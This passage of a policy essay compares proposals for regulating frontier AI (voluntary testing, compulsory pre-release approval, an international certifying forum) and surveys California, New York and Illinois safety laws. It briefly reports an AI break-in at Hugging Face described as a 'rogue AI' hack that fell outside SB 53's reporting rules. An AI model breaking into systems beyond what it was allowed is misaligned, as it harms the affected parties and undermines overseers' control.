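Kahn overstates the case in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. Congress has created similar arrangements elsewhere, and the one for electricity is a better precedent for Hassabis's plan. Power companies formed a council in 1968 to write voluntary reliability standards after a large blackout. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken the standards. Congress passed a law in 2005, and since 2007 the same private organisation has enforced compulsory standards under a federal energy regulator, with fines that can reach $1 million a day. The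 voluntary period had the advantage of producing standards that were ready for the law to adopt, but it lasted nearly 40 years and ended only after the second blackout.

### Three designs for AI

Hassabis's plan could follow that path faster, since he wants the tests to become a condition of selling in the United States once they have been shown to work. The plan begins without new legislation, lets the testers learn before their mistakes become binding, and has attracted people who dislike regulation, including David Sacks. Its weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told reporters that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. A fixed date in the body's charter would help a little, but a law passed now that took effect in two years unless Congress cancelled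 it would help much more, because opponents would have to win a vote to keep the system voluntary.

Amodei wants to skip the voluntary stage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he argued in June that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party in four risk areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, or reverse its deployment. OpenAI had published its own domestic plan eight days before Anthropic's. The main difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

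The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for an AI agency, has for decades had the power to refuse to certify an aircraft, and commercial flying has become extremely safe. But it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency with full legal power can still depend on the company it regulates for expertise. An AI agency would have this problem from the start, because most people who can test frontier models work for the developers.

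Altman's proposal addresses a gap in the other two. As Axios summarises it, he wants an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. An American rule can constrain a foreign company that wants American customers but, as Kahn points out, not a government that builds a model for its own army. Altman's forum might, if the government valued access enough. The comparison with nuclear inspection is loose because a government can copy a model's weights onto a disk, whereas inspectors can count and seal uranium. The forum would also take the longest to set up, and a country with good models of its own, such as China, would have the least reason to want access to American ones.

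The designs could be combined. An American agency could approve models using tests that SAFA's auditors run, while diplomats negotiate the international part. Two of the federal bills now under discussion, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations, so SAFA or its auditors might end up in roughly the BBFC's position, as private bodies exercising public authority. A third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

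### The case against compulsory approval

One good argument against compulsory approval is that tests of dangerous abilities are unreliable, and a legal veto makes their errors more harmful. Suppose that 2 of the next 40 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. On average it will block 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models will be safe. Blocking those safe models may well be worth it if the dangerous ones could cause a disaster. But some of them would have helped hospitals find flaws in their software, and an official who blocks them will rarely be blamed.

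AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Approval would also be harder for startups to afford than for the three companies planning SAFA.

Legal backing also carries a political risk. The Commerce Department's testing center would be an obvious home for an approval system, but the administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director resigned after about three months. A center with that much turnover could struggle to judge models consistently. A president could also use a legal veto to punish a developer he disliked, which a private body without that veto couldn't do for him.

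These objections are better arguments for published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal than for having no veto. Granting licences automatically when the agency misses its deadline would prevent much of the delay, although it would be a bad rule for open weights. The objection that tests are immature is harder to answer, and may be a good reason to limit the veto at first to the clearest dangers.

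Compulsory approval looks more likely than it did in the summer. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But the president could veto a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

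### What state laws already require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. A company can still revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. It also has some incentive to promise less, because a vague promise is difficult to break.

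A much stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became weaker still during drafting. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the law's key definitions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final version only lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature.

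Those definitions soon mattered because the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Its reporting rules focus on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside them. Yet a regulator would most want to hear about this kind of early warning.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reviews SB 53 a year after it passed and defends its general approach. Governments that regulate early may lock in mistakes, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives the state some means of checking it. The report says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It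 also recommends more outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents, and calls the law a "critical first step". That seems right, although the first year has mostly produced information about risks rather than proof that the law reduced them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is less than an average day's revenue for any company covered. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

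None of the three requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found no California law that sets a safety standard a frontier model must meet before release. Two newer California laws prepare for outside checks without requiring them. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with the criteria due by May 2027, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability in a later lawsuit. This could give SAFA's certificates some legal weight without a licensing law, if its auditors qualified. It would also make a careless auditor more dangerous, because a developer could show a weak audit to a jury.

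California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, announced recommendations for compulsory standards written by the state, independent testing during training and before release, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. A year earlier, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) had criticised the existing law for lacking emergency powers.

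Most of this would need new legislation, and an ordinary California bill takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent. The Justice Department has a task force that challenges state AI laws in court. A shutdown order would be particularly hard to defend because a model that runs in California usually serves customers in every other state.
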